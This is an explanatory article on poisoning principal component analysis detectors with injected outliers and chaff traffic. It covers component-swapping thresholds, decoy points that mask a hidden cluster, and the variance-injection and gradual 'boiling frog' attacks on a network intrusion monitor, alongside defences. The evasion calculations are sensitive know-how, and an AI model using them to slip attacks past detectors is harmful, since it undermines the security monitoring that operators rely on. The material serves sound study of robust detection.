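# Poisoning principal component analysis with injected outliers: attacks and defences

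## Principal component analysis and how detectors use it

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that summarises many measurements of each item in a few new numbers, by finding the directions in which the items differ most. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace it to Pearson and Hotelling, and add that it became practical for all but small data sets only when electronic computers arrived decades later. *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) still counts it among the workhorse techniques of statistical analysis.

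Engineers also use PCA to detect anomalies, such as intrusions in network traffic, doctored pictures in a training set or hostile contributions to a shared model. These detectors learn their directions from data, so an attacker who can add to the data can move the directions. Poisoning means tampering with the data or updates from which a system learns, so that it later makes the errors the attacker wants. Outlier injection is poisoning with points, or extra variation, far from the bulk of the data. It works against PCA because of how PCA computes its directions.

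### From averages to directions

Suppose an engineer measures the traffic on two network links, A and B, five times, in megabytes per second: (2, 7), (4, 11), (5, 10), (6, 9) and (8, 13). Link A averages 5 and link B averages 10. PCA first centres the data by subtracting these averages from every reading, so (2, 7) becomes (−3, −3).

The variance of a link is roughly the average squared distance of its readings from their mean. By convention, the sum of squared distances is divided by one less than the number of readings, here 4. Link A has variance (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5, and so does link B. The covariance measures whether the links move together. For each reading, the engineer multiplies the two centred values, then averages the products in the same way: (9 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 9) / 4 = 4. The result is positive, so the links tend to rise and fall together. These figures form a square table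 called the covariance matrix, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). For a hundred links, the matrix would have a hundred rows and a hundred columns, but the calculation would be the same.

Neither link alone gives the direction of greatest variance. Finding it involves projecting the points onto lines through the centre of the cloud. Projection moves each point onto a line at a right angle to that line, and the place where the point lands is its score. The two lines that matter here are the rising diagonal, on which both links increase by the same amount, and the falling diagonal, on which A increases as B decreases.

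| Reading (A, B) | After centring | Score on rising diagonal | Score on falling diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 7) | (−3, −3) | −4.24 | 0 |
| (4, 11) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |
| (5, 10) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 9) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (8, 13) | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 |

The scores on the rising diagonal have variance (18 + 18) / 4 = 9, and those on the falling diagonal have variance (2 + 2) / 4 = 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the rising diagonal's direction, (1, 1), gives (9, 9), which points the same way but is nine times as long. Multiplying it by the falling diagonal's direction, (1, −1), gives (1, −1) again. A direction that a matrix stretches without turning is called an eigenvector, and the amount of stretching is its eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue is also the variance of the data along that direction.

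*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that the variance along any direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with weights that depend on how closely the direction lines up with each eigenvector. The eigenvalues here are 9 and 1, so no direction can have a variance above 9. The axis of link A lies exactly halfway between the two diagonals, so its variance is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, the figure found above.

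The rising diagonal is therefore the first principal component of these readings, and the falling diagonal is the second. If each reading had more measurements, each further component would be the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. (Jolliffe and Cadima prefer to reserve the term for the scores, but *Learning with Covariance Matrices* records the common usage, in which the component is the direction itself.) The first few are called the leading components. The difference in variance between one component and the next is the eigengap, here 9 − 1 = 8. If the eigengap were zero, the cloud would be round, with equal variance in every direction, and there would be no leading component.

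In the example, the leading component accounts for 9 of the 10 units of total variance, or 90%. Variance can be almost as concentrated in real data. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth and find 78.8% of the variance in the first component, which reflects overall size, and 16.7% in the second, which reflects shape. Analysts often keep enough components to cover a fixed share of the total variance, and 70% is a common but subjective cut-off.

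PCA relies on the assumption, stated explicitly in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014), that large variance indicates important structure. The tutorial's example is a ball on a spring, filmed by three cameras that together record six coordinates, although the ball moves along a single line. If the cameras record with little noise, most of the variance comes from the spring's motion, and PCA recovers the line. But PCA cannot distinguish this variance from variance that an attacker adds.

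### The residual test and the projection test

Once a detector has its components, it can split any new reading into a score along the leading component and a residual, the part left over. Two more readings from the links, (7, 8) and (11, 16), become (2, −2) and (6, 6) after centring.

A residual test treats the leading components as a description of normal behaviour and flags readings far from the space they span. It flags (7, 8). Neither value is unusual alone, since link A has carried 8 and link B has carried as little as 7, but A is above its average while B is below its own, which puts the reading 2.83 away from the rising diagonal. The same test passes (11, 16), which lies on the diagonal, although both links are busier than the engineer has ever seen them. A projection test instead flags readings with large scores along a leading component, so it flags (11, 16), which has a score of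 8.49, and passes (7, 8), which has a score of zero.

The second distance is three times the first, but the two readings are equally unusual relative to the variance in their directions. Dividing the square of each distance by that variance gives 8 / 1 = 8 for (7, 8) and 72 / 9 = 8 for (11, 16). For any point, the sum of these ratios over all the components is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from the mean that accounts for the shape of the cloud.

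Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, plot both kinds of distance on one chart, using a robust version of the score distance. In their terms, (7, 8) is an orthogonal outlier. The other reading, (11, 16), is a "good leverage point", because a point far out along the right line helps to determine that line. "Good" here refers to the accuracy of the fit, and in network data such a point may still be a flood of hostile traffic. Points that are far out by both distances are "bad leverage points", and these typically tilt the components of ordinary PCA towards themselves.

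The two tests can also rest on opposite assumptions about the leading component. A traffic monitor that uses the residual test relies on the leading components to describe honest traffic. The projection test can instead be used on the assumption that the attacker may have produced the leading component. If a small group of points lies far out in a shared direction, it supplies much of the variance, so the leading component points towards the group and its members get the largest scores. The spectral-signature defence against doctored training images relies on this. An attacker therefore tries to turn the leading components towards the harmful points when facing a residual test, but tries to keep those points from affecting the leading component when facing a projection test.

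### An intrusion detector that runs both tests

In *A Novel Anomaly Detection Scheme Based on Principal Component Classifier* (2003), Shyu, Chen and colleagues described a detector that applies both tests to every network connection. They used 34 numeric features of each connection in the KDD Cup 1999 data, a public collection of connections labelled as normal or as attacks. They first rescaled each feature to have variance 1, so that no feature would dominate the leading components just because its units produce large numbers.

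Of the 34 components, they kept the five leading ones, called the major components, which together explain about half of the total variance, and the six or seven with eigenvalues below 0.20, called the minor components. For each connection, the detector divides the squared score on each component by that component's eigenvalue and adds up the results separately for the major and minor components. It raises an alarm if either sum exceeds its threshold. A high major sum points to an extreme value in some feature, as with (11, 16). A high minor sum means that the features do not follow their usual relation to one another, as with (7, 8). For an overall false alarm rate of 2%, each threshold is set so that 98.99% of the training connections fall below it.

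Shyu and colleagues trained the detector on 5,000 normal connections and tested it on 92,279 normal ones and 39,674 attacks, repeating the experiment with five different training samples. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, it caught 98.94% of the attacks on average and raised false alarms on 0.92% of normal connections. A nearest-neighbour method caught 58.25% at the same setting. The density-based local outlier factor caught almost none at 1% but 98.70% at 4%. The benefit of using both sums was clearest for a small class of 414 surveillance attacks. At a 10% false alarm rate, the major components alone caught 64% of them, the minor components alone caught 67%, and the combination caught 83%.

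These figures are good, but the test conditions were favourable. The training and test connections came from the same file, because the competition's own test file followed a different distribution, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the detector would perform on a network whose traffic patterns change. The detector also leaves out about two thirds of the components, and the paper acknowledges that it loses some power compared with the full Mahalanobis distance as a result.

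The step before the PCA matters more for poisoning. To keep outliers in the training data from distorting the components, Shyu and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance of every training connection, discarded the most extreme 0.5% (25 out of 5,000) and recomputed the mean and covariance from the rest. They argue that this trimming, repeated if necessary, lets the detector learn from data that contains some hidden intrusions. Their experiments do not test that claim, since every training connection was normal. The trimming also starts from the ordinary mean and covariance, which the outliers may already have distorted.

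### Why a few extreme points weigh so much

Variance adds up squared distances from the centre, so a point's influence grows with the square of its distance. Among the five original readings, (8, 13) is three times as far from the centre as (6, 9) and contributes nine times as much to the total, 18 against 2. A sixth reading ten times as far out as (8, 13) would raise the total from 40 to 1,540, even after the mean shifts towards it. Almost all the variance would then lie along the line from the centre to that one reading.

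Such a point may be hard to spot. Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate this with five measurements of a length, all close to 6.3. When a misplaced decimal point turns 6.31 into 63.1, the mean jumps from 6.29 to 17.65, and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, goes from 0.035 to 25.41. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, but the wrong value scores only 1.79 because it has pulled the mean towards itself and inflated the standard deviation. When the median replaces the mean, and a measure of spread based on medians replaces the standard deviation, the same value scores 1,277.5.

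Masking occurs when outliers distort the mean or covariance that a detector uses to find outliers, and so hide themselves or one another. Swamping is the reverse error, in which distorted estimates make normal points look like outliers. Masking can happen in PCA without an attacker. Rousseeuw and Hubert examined the spectra of 180 archaeological glass vessels at 750 wavelengths. A robust form of PCA revealed a substantial number of bad leverage points, but ordinary PCA missed the outliers because they had tilted its components towards themselves. An attacker can also cause masking deliberately. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019) describes an attacker who feeds a detector false readings just inside its tolerated range until the threshold has moved far enough for the real attack to pass.

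The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest contamination fraction that can push it arbitrarily far off. The contamination fraction, written ε, is the share of all points that the attacker controls. One bad value among n can move a mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which is practically zero for large data sets. The same is true of the standard deviation and the covariance matrix. The median has a breakdown point of about one half, and no method can improve on that, since beyond one half the bad points are the majority. A high breakdown point rules out unlimited error below the threshold, but an attacker may need only a modest error.

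*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes an attacker who can insert a few points with any values from one who can alter many or all of the points, but each only to a limited degree. A spammer who sends messages to a filter fits the insertion model, and ε describes that threat well because it counts the attacker's points. Someone who adds traffic to a network fits the alteration model, because each data point covers a period of time and includes everyone else's traffic. The size of the change is a better measure of that attack. Both attacks work by corrupting the training data, so retraining a detector regularly on fresh data gives attackers repeated opportunities.

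### Terms from machine learning

PCA also applies to the numbers inside a machine-learning model. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes to reduce the model's error. The gradient lists how fast the error would change with each parameter, and each training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. A representation is the vector, or list, of internal activations that a network computes for one input, such as a photograph. A gradient or a representation is a point in a space of many dimensions, much as a reading of two links is a point in a plane, so PCA gives it a score and a residual too.

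A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Since the model can behave normally on all other inputs, an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on data that stay with them, and each sends a central server only its proposed change to the model, the client update. A hostile participant can therefore corrupt the model directly, without adding examples to anyone else's data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, lists data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning as separate attacks.

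## How injected points turn a leading component

A single point far enough from the rest can determine the direction of the leading component in a small data set. With a larger data set, the attacker must choose how many points to inject, how far out to put them, and in which direction. This follows from a short calculation with the covariance matrix.

### When two components change places

Suppose the clean data have mean zero, variance λ1 along their leading component, and variance λu along the second. The attacker controls a share ε of all the points and puts them all in one place, a distance a along the second component.

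The injected points score zero on the first axis, so the variance there falls slightly, to (1 − ε)λ1. On the second axis, the clean points contribute (1 − ε)λu, and the separation between the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)a². (This already allows for the mean, which moves a distance ε·a towards the injected points.) The total is (1 − ε)(λu + ε·a²). The factor 1 − ε appears on both axes and cancels, so the second component becomes the leading one when

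ε·a² > λ1 − λu

The right-hand side is the eigengap of the clean data. With λ1 = 4, λu = 1 and ε = 2%, a² must exceed 3 / 0.02 = 150, so a must exceed about 12.2. In a data set of 1,000 points, 20 injected points at that distance are enough. If the attacker puts half of them on each side of the centre, the mean does not move and the required distance drops to 12.1.

If a residual test keeps only one component, a hostile reading at distance 10 along the second axis has a residual of 10 before the attack and zero once the components have swapped places. The honest points' residuals now lie along the old leading axis, where their standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, so a threshold fitted to the poisoned data will also be looser.

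An attacker facing a projection test wants to stay below the threshold. Suppose the attacker injects twenty points that lie ten standard deviations out on the second axis and have zero projection on the first. Then ε·a² = 2, which is less than 3, so the leading component does not move.

Since the threshold depends on the product ε·a², the attacker can inject fewer points by placing them farther away. The table gives the distance needed for several shares of injected points when the eigengap is 3. The last column gives the distance from the poisoned mean in standard deviations of the poisoned data, as a defender without clean data would calculate it.

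| Share of points injected | Distance needed | Standard deviations from the poisoned mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54.8 | 27.4 |
| 1% | 17.3 | 8.6 |
| 2% | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 18.75% | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The last row also shows the effect of a cap on length. If the defender discards or shortens every point longer than 4, as some servers do with client updates, a² cannot exceed 16, and the attacker needs a share of at least 3 / 16 = 18.75% to swap the components. Splitting the points between both sides lowers this to 15.8%. Without a cap, any share is enough, because the attacker can move the points further out.

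Large groups of injected points also mask themselves. When they make up about 11% or more of the data, injected points at the required distance lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the poisoned mean.

### Turning the component by degrees

Points placed exactly on the second axis have no effect on the leading component until they reach the threshold, and then the component jumps by 90°. Points placed midway between the two axes turn it gradually, because they add covariance as well as variance. Write s for ε·a². Apart from the factor 1 − ε, which does not affect directions, the covariance matrix now has rows (4 + s/2, s/2) and (s/2, 1 + s/2). In a matrix of this size, the leading eigenvector makes an angle θ with the first axis, where tan 2θ is twice the off-diagonal entry divided by the difference between the diagonal ones. Here

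tan 2θ = s / 3 = ε·a² / 3

With ε = 2% and a² = 150, tan 2θ is 1, so the component turns by θ = 22.5°. The same 20 points turn it by 4.7° at distance 5 and by 38° at distance 24.5. The angle never reaches 45°, because the component can at most line up with the injected points.

When s is smaller than the eigengap g, the injected points turn the leading component most if they lie beyond the midway position, at an angle φ from the component that satisfies cos 2φ = −s/g. The component then turns by an angle θ, where sin 2θ = s/g. For s = 1.5 and g = 3, the best angle is φ = 60°, which turns the component by 15°, compared with 13.3° from the midway position. The best angle approaches 90° as s approaches g.

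In *Adversarial Principal Component Analysis*, Pimentel-Alarcón, Biswas and Solís-Lemus (2017) worked out where an adversary should place a single outlier of fixed length to tilt the subspace spanned by the components PCA keeps as far as possible. They assumed that the original data have no variance outside that subspace. Components with more variance are harder to tilt, so the adversary should target the weakest one kept. For an outlier of length 1, the best angle from that component is ½ arccos(−1/σ²), where σ² is the sum of the squared scores along the component.

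This is the rule above with s replaced by 1 and g by σ². For σ² = 2, it again puts the sample at 60° and turns the leading component by 15°. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues were interested mainly in subspace clustering, which sorts points by the subspaces they lie in, rather than in security. They used the worst possible outlier to bound the clustering errors.

### The Davis–Kahan bound

A defender usually does not know where the attacker will put the points, and so needs a limit that holds for every placement. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about how far eigenvectors move when a matrix changes, provides one. In a common form it states that

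sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λ1 − λ2)

where E is the change in the covariance matrix, ‖E‖ is the most by which E stretches any vector of length 1, and λ1 − λ2 is the eigengap before the change. In the running example, ‖E‖ is s once the common factor 1 − ε has dropped out.

Capping the length of injected points lets this bound guarantee a maximum turn. If no injected point is longer than 4 and the attacker controls 2% of the data, s is at most 0.32, so sin θ is at most 0.21 and the component turns by no more than about 12°. The exact formula gives a worst case of 3°, so the bound holds but is loose. At s = 1.5, well before the components change places, the right-hand side reaches 1 and the bound no longer limits the angle, although the worst possible turn is still only 15°.

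The bound also needs a limit on how far away the injected points can lie, because the contamination fraction alone does not bound ‖E‖. If the eigengap is close to zero, even a tiny change in the covariance matrix can turn the component a long way. Huang, Hogg and Villar (2020), in *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions*, use a similar condition to derive their sharper error bounds for regression on principal components. They assume that sampling error changes the covariance matrix by less than a quarter of the smallest gap next to any leading eigenvalue.

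A large ‖E‖ can leave the leading component unmoved. For example, twenty points at distance 100 along that component give s = 200 but do not turn it. When a detector keeps several components, the relevant gap for a residual test is between the last component kept and the first one dropped. If an attacker swaps the first and second of five kept components, the space they span stays the same, and so does every residual.

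### An attacker who can alter every point

Adding points is a fairly inefficient way to turn a component. Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, worked out the most damaging change an adversary can make if they see the whole data set and can alter any number in it. The only limit is an energy budget η, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They measure damage by the largest angle between the subspaces PCA finds before and after the attack.

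They begin with rank-one changes, which move every point along one common direction by different amounts. Changing a sample, inserting a sample and deleting a feature are all rank-one changes. Their results use the singular value of each component, which is the square root of the sum of squared scores along it. For example, 1,000 points with variances 4 and 1 along two components have singular values of about 63.2 and 31.6.

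If PCA keeps k components, a rank-one change can rotate the subspace by 90 degrees once the budget η reaches σk − σk+1, the difference between the last singular value kept and the first one dropped. Without the rank limit, a budget of (σk − σk+1)/√2 is enough. Below these budgets, the best attack changes only those two components.

In the example with k = 1, the rank-one attack needs a budget of 31.6. It doubles every point's score on the second axis, raising the standard deviation there from 1 to 2 to match the first axis. The attack without a rank limit needs only 22.4, because it shrinks the first standard deviation from 2 to 1.5 while stretching the second from 1 to 1.5. By the same measure, the 20 injected points at distance 12.2 need a budget of 54.8. Altering existing points takes less budget because variance depends on squares. Moving a point from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the sum of squares,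 whereas injecting a new point at distance 1 adds only 1.

Adding a sample turns the subspace less than altering the existing data does, and the relative difference is greatest for small budgets. When the original data lie entirely within the subspace that PCA keeps, the best rank-one change to the data turns that subspace by an angle θ with sin θ = η/σk, while one added sample of length η gives sin 2θ = η²/σk². With a budget η of half σk, the rank-one change turns the subspace by 30° and the added sample by about 7°.

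Li and colleagues found the same ordering in a simulation with random 5 × 5 matrices. Both optimal attacks did much better than adding one sample, and better than the best of 100,000 random changes at each budget. They then attacked a regression that predicts the octane rating of gasoline from its spectrum, using 60 samples measured at 401 wavelengths and keeping four components. The fit got worse on both the training and test samples as the budget grew. Under the attack without a rank limit, the fit collapsed when η passed (σ4 − σ5)/√2, as the theory predicts.

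Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and rewrite the entire data set, which few attackers can do. In the 2020 journal version, they defend this assumption as a worst case and point out that their result therefore limits the damage from any change with the same energy. Their attack also leaves no obvious outliers. Doubling all the scores on the second axis doubles their standard deviation, so every point stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean. A defender could notice the change only by comparing the data with an earlier copy or by knowing how much variance that axis should have.

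### Does a strong point have to stand out?

When an attacker can add only one point, the strength of the attack is closely tied to how visible the point is. Huang, Hogg and Villar concluded this by comparing two kinds of regression. One of them, ordinary least squares, fits an outcome to all the features at once. When there are more features than samples, a single added point can do unlimited damage to it without being large. The attacker places the point almost but not exactly in the space spanned by the other points. This gives the data a new direction with a tiny variance. Least squares in effect divides by that variance, so its predictions can become very inaccurate.

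Regression on principal components discards directions with little variance, so the same point does little harm. An added point can affect the regression by changing the smallest retained eigenvalue only if it lies outside the space of the leading components and its length grows with the number of samples. Huang, Hogg and Villar conclude that such a point will look like an outlier if the sample is large and the leading components hold most of the variance.

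The running example gives the same result. One point among n has a share of 1/n, so it must lie further out than √(3n) to make the components change places. That is about 55 for 1,000 points and 1,732 for a million. But if an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, the required distance stays the same however large the data set becomes. It is 12.2 with 2% of the data and 4 with 18.75%. The conclusion about one point therefore does not apply to an attacker who can create accounts, upload images or send traffic in proportion to everyone else.

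Their experiments support the comparison with least squares more than the general claim. They added one poisoned point of length 1 to 64 samples and kept 32 components, which they had given much larger variances than the rest. The error of least squares rose sharply when there were more features than samples, while regression on components stayed accurate. However, they designed the attack against least squares, and leave attacks designed against regression on components as an open problem. They also warn that the attack becomes considerably more powerful if the analyst keeps so many components that one of them has low variance.

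The same tension appears outside PCA. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied poisoning of LASSO, a regression method that selects a small set of useful features. They repeated an earlier attack that moved a poisoned point step by step towards greater damage, and the point ended up on the edge of the permitted region, a boundary the attacker had chosen arbitrarily. If the boundary is tight enough to make the point hard to notice, the point is nearly harmless, but widening it enough to cause harm makes the point easy for a simple outlier detector to remove.

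Frederickson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for unusual-looking points from the attacker's objective. In one version, the penalty is infinite if the poisoned point is further than a chosen distance from its nearest neighbour in the data. A similar check would be a weak defence against PCA poisoning if the defender ran it on the poisoned data, because 20 points injected at the same spot are each other's nearest neighbours. It would work if it measured distances only to points the defender already trusted.

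### Using visible points as decoys

An attacker can also sacrifice some points to mask others. The following invented example applies this to a projection test.

In an example with 1,000 points in three dimensions, 970 are clean, with variances of 4, 1 and 1 along the three axes. The attacker wants a cluster of 20 points at distance 20 on the third axis to stay in the training data. Alone, the cluster would be easy to find because it would make the third axis the leading component and receive the largest scores. So the attacker adds ten decoys on the second axis, five at +40 and five at −40.

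| Axis | Variance with decoys | Variance after removing the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| First (clean data only) | 3.88 | 3.92 |
| Second (decoys) | 16.97 | 0.98 |
| Third (hidden cluster) | 8.81 | 8.90 |

With the decoys present, the second axis is the leading component. The decoys score 40 in absolute value and the hidden cluster scores zero, lower than almost every clean point. A defender who removes the ten highest-scoring points will catch all the decoys and may conclude that the test has worked, but stopping there leaves the cluster in the data.

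If the defender recomputes the components after removing the decoys, the leading component lies along the third axis. The cluster now scores 19.6 on that axis, where the honest points have a standard deviation of 1, so a second pass removes the cluster. The repeated filters that some defences apply to gradients work the same way. In this example the defender could also have caught the cluster in the first pass by checking scores on the two leading components, but an attacker with enough points could put decoys on more axes.

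## A network traffic monitor poisoned with extra traffic

An attacker who targets a network monitor can only add to other users' traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed that this is enough to make a well-known PCA detector miss attacks. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes the detector, the attacks and the experiments much more fully.

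### Lakhina's detector

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot published the detector in 2004. It monitors a backbone network, which carries an internet provider's traffic between cities. A flow is all the customer traffic that enters the network at one node and leaves at another, travelling over one or more links. The detector looks for flows with an unusual volume. The main example is a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker floods a victim with traffic until it can no longer serve anyone else.

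Operators can measure the total volume on each link, but they cannot easily measure each flow. A link carries many flows at once, so a flood in one of them may be hard to see in the total. Suppose a flow uses an entry link, two inner links and an exit link. One extra unit of traffic in this flow raises the reading on each of these links by one unit. The flow's route vector has a 1 for each of these four links and a 0 for every other link, so a flood of volume δ adds δ times the route vector to the network's readings.

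Lakhina and his co-authors found that four principal components captured most of the variance in link traffic on Abilene, a research network connecting American universities. Their detector uses the space spanned by these components as the normal subspace and runs a residual test on each five-minute slot. It raises an alarm if the squared residual exceeds a threshold called the Q-statistic, which is meant to give a chosen false alarm rate if the residuals follow a normal distribution.

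Traffic patterns drift, so the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that the method assumes this traffic contains nothing malicious.

The detector is more sensitive to floods on some routes than on others. Nelson measures this with the residual rate, the length of the part of the route vector that lies outside the normal subspace. The four-link route vector has length √4 = 2, so each unit of flood traffic can add at most 2 units to the residual. If the normal subspace turns until it is about 14.5° from the route vector, the residual rate falls to 2 × sin 14.5° = 0.5, and a flood must be four times as large to leave the same residual as it would at the maximum rate. The attacker adds extra traffic to turn the subspace this way before the flood begins.

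### How chaff raises the variance

During the training week, the attacker sends spurious traffic, called chaff, along the route they plan to attack. The operator then retrains the detector on that week's traffic, and the attacker launches the flood the following week. Nelson assumes that the attacker controls some customers' machines at the entry node or has broken into a router there. The attacker cannot delay or discard other people's traffic. They also cannot falsify the router's traffic reports, because reports from neighbouring nodes would expose the inconsistency.

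Chaff crosses every link on the route, so it makes the traffic on those links rise and fall together. If the chaff's volume has variance V and is independent of the other traffic, it adds 4V to the variance along the direction of a four-link route. Once this extra variance is large compared with the gap between the variances of the fourth and fifth components, the normal subspace turns towards the route, as the threshold calculation above suggests.

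The timing of the chaff matters as well as its volume. In a hypothetical example, a link carries 80 units of traffic in half its time slots and 120 in the other half. The attacker can add at most 10 units per slot on average.

| Chaff added | Resulting volumes | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80, 120 | 100 | 400 |
| 10 in every slot | 90, 130 | 110 | 400 |
| 20 or nothing, by coin toss | 80, 100, 120, 140 | 110 | 500 |
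| 20 in busy slots only | 80, 140 | 110 | 900 |

A steady stream of chaff raises the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. Random chaff adds its own variance of 100. Chaff sent only in busy slots adds the same 100, plus 400 from twice its covariance with the existing traffic. The total of 500 is five times the variance added by random chaff of the same total volume.

### Three attackers with different knowledge

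Nelson compared attackers who know nothing about the traffic, who can see one link, and who can see the whole network.

The uninformed attacker decides at random in each slot whether to add a fixed amount of chaff, as in the third row of the table.

The locally informed attacker can see the current volume on the entry link. This is realistic, since many networks export traffic reports that an attacker might intercept, and a compromised router would show the volume directly. The attacker uses a rule called Add-More-If-Bigger, which adds (x − α)^θ units of chaff when the link's volume x is above a chosen level α, usually the average, and none otherwise. With α = 100 and θ = 1, this rule gives the last row of the table. In real traffic, where the volume exceeds α by different amounts in different slots, a larger θ puts a greater share of the chaff into the busiest slots.

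The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff to any of them. Nobody could do this in practice, but Nelson included the case to find out how much damage chaff could do. This attacker's problem is to find the largest flood that the poisoned detector will let through:

maximise δ, such that

- a detector trained on X + A raises no alarm at x + δr
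- the total chaff in A stays within a fixed budget
- no entry of A is negative

Here X is the link traffic in the training week, A is the chaff added to each link in each slot, x is the traffic at the time of the flood, and r is the target's route vector. The problem is hard to solve exactly because any change in A also changes the components and the threshold.

Nelson therefore simplified the problem by assuming that the traffic has equal variance along a few directions and none along the rest. The attacker then aims to make the length of (X + A)r as large as possible within the budget. This product lists the combined traffic on the target's links in each slot, with X first centred on its mean. Nelson maximised its length by changing A in small steps that increased it, correcting A after each step to keep it within the limits.

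The solution puts all the chaff on the target route's own links. In the simplified problem, chaff on any other link is multiplied by zero, so it uses up the budget and achieves nothing, even if that link carries a very large flow that already dominates the leading components and shares some links with the target. This result depends on the simplification, and Nelson acknowledges that the equal-variance assumption does not hold for real traffic. If the result also holds approximately for the exact problem, an attacker confined to one entry node loses little by being unable to reach the other links.

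### What happened on Abilene

The experiments used traffic recorded on the Abilene network between March and September 2004. The network had 12 nodes, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 flows, since traffic can also enter and leave at the same node. Each of the 15 connections between nodes counts as two links, one in each direction, and each node also has an entry link and an exit link, for a total of 54 links. Each week contains 2,016 five-minute slots.

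Nelson trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next. To simulate a denial-of-service attack, he replaced the volume of one flow in one time slot with a fixed value, 1.5 times the cutoff that Lakhina's team had used for anomalies. He then recalculated the link readings and recorded whether the detector raised an alarm. Repeating this for every flow in every slot gave 290,304 simulated attacks. He chose these two weeks because the detector missed the fewest attacks in them, so the baseline reflects its best performance.

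Two flows were vulnerable even without poisoning. Nelson trained the detector separately on each of the 24 weeks of data and calculated the residual rate of every flow. The median rate was above 1 for 99% of the flows. The exceptions were two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which had consistently low rates, so an attacker could send a large flood along either of them without any preparation. These two flows cannot account for most of the baseline errors. Attacks on them made up only 2 / 144, or 1.4%, of all attacks, and the detector missed 3.67% in the test week.

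Chaff made many more routes vulnerable. Nelson poisoned each flow in turn and measured chaff as the average increase in traffic on the links along the flow's route. At a 10% increase, the locally informed attacker raised the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28%. The globally informed attacker raised it to 38% with the same increase and to about 90% with a 30% increase. The uninformed attacker had the least success. Nelson considers the local attack the best compromise for a real attacker, since adding 30% more traffic would probably attract attention. Abilene's routes use 4.5 links on average, so a 10% increase along one route is a smaller increase across the whole network.

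The 2008 paper by Rubinstein and colleagues gives somewhat lower figures for the same local rule. The detector missed 4% of attacks before poisoning. That rate doubled when traffic along the poisoned route rose by 4%, and reached 24% when it rose by 10%. In *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein describes the increase from 10% more traffic as sevenfold, while Nelson calls it nearly eightfold.

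An operator might try to compensate by lowering the alarm threshold. Nelson tested this by varying the threshold over its whole range and comparing the share of attacks caught with the share of normal traffic flagged (the false alarm rate). He estimated the false alarm rate using only slots in which a flow stayed close to its smoothed trend, because the recorded traffic may contain real anomalies. With 10% chaff, the trade-off was much worse than on clean data. With 20% chaff, the detector was on average close to random guessing, whatever the threshold.

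Rubinstein and colleagues report that keeping more components does not help either, although their short paper gives no figures. This is probably because each extra component enlarges the space that the detector treats as normal, which can only reduce the residual that a flood leaves. The later components also tend to have similar variances, so an attacker needs less chaff to push the target route into the components the detector keeps. The team's defence, ANTIDOTE, instead replaces variance with a measure of spread that is less sensitive to outliers.

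### Poisoning a little more each week

Because the monitor is retrained weekly, the attacker can also start with a small amount of chaff and increase it gradually, instead of sending it all in one week. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale in which a frog fails to notice that its water is slowly heating up.

In Nelson's version, the operator also runs the current detector on the past week's traffic before each retraining and discards every slot it flags. The first training week is clean. In the second week, the attacker adds a small amount of chaff, most of which passes the check and enters the next training set. This turns the normal subspace slightly towards the target route, so the next detector accepts a little more chaff. The attacker repeats this until they are ready to launch the flood.

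Nelson tested this attack on simulated traffic because the Abilene recordings changed so much over the six months that, even without poisoning, a detector trained on one week often performed badly on the next. For each flow, he fitted a repeating pattern with cycles ranging from 90 minutes to seven days, then added random noise and occasional harmless surges. The simulated traffic has the same statistical properties every week, which suits PCA well. He argues that if the attack works under these conditions, it probably works in more realistic ones too. That is plausible, but the simulation cannot show how fast the attack would work on a live network, where ordinary changes in traffic could hide the chaff or undo some of its effect.

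He compared four weekly growth rates for average traffic on the attacked links. The last column of the table gives each rate compounded over the period shown.

| Weekly growth | Length of poisoning | Attacks missed | Total growth in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 weeks | over 50% | 22% |
| 5% | 3 weeks | 50% | 16% |
| 15% | 3 weeks | over 70% | 52% |

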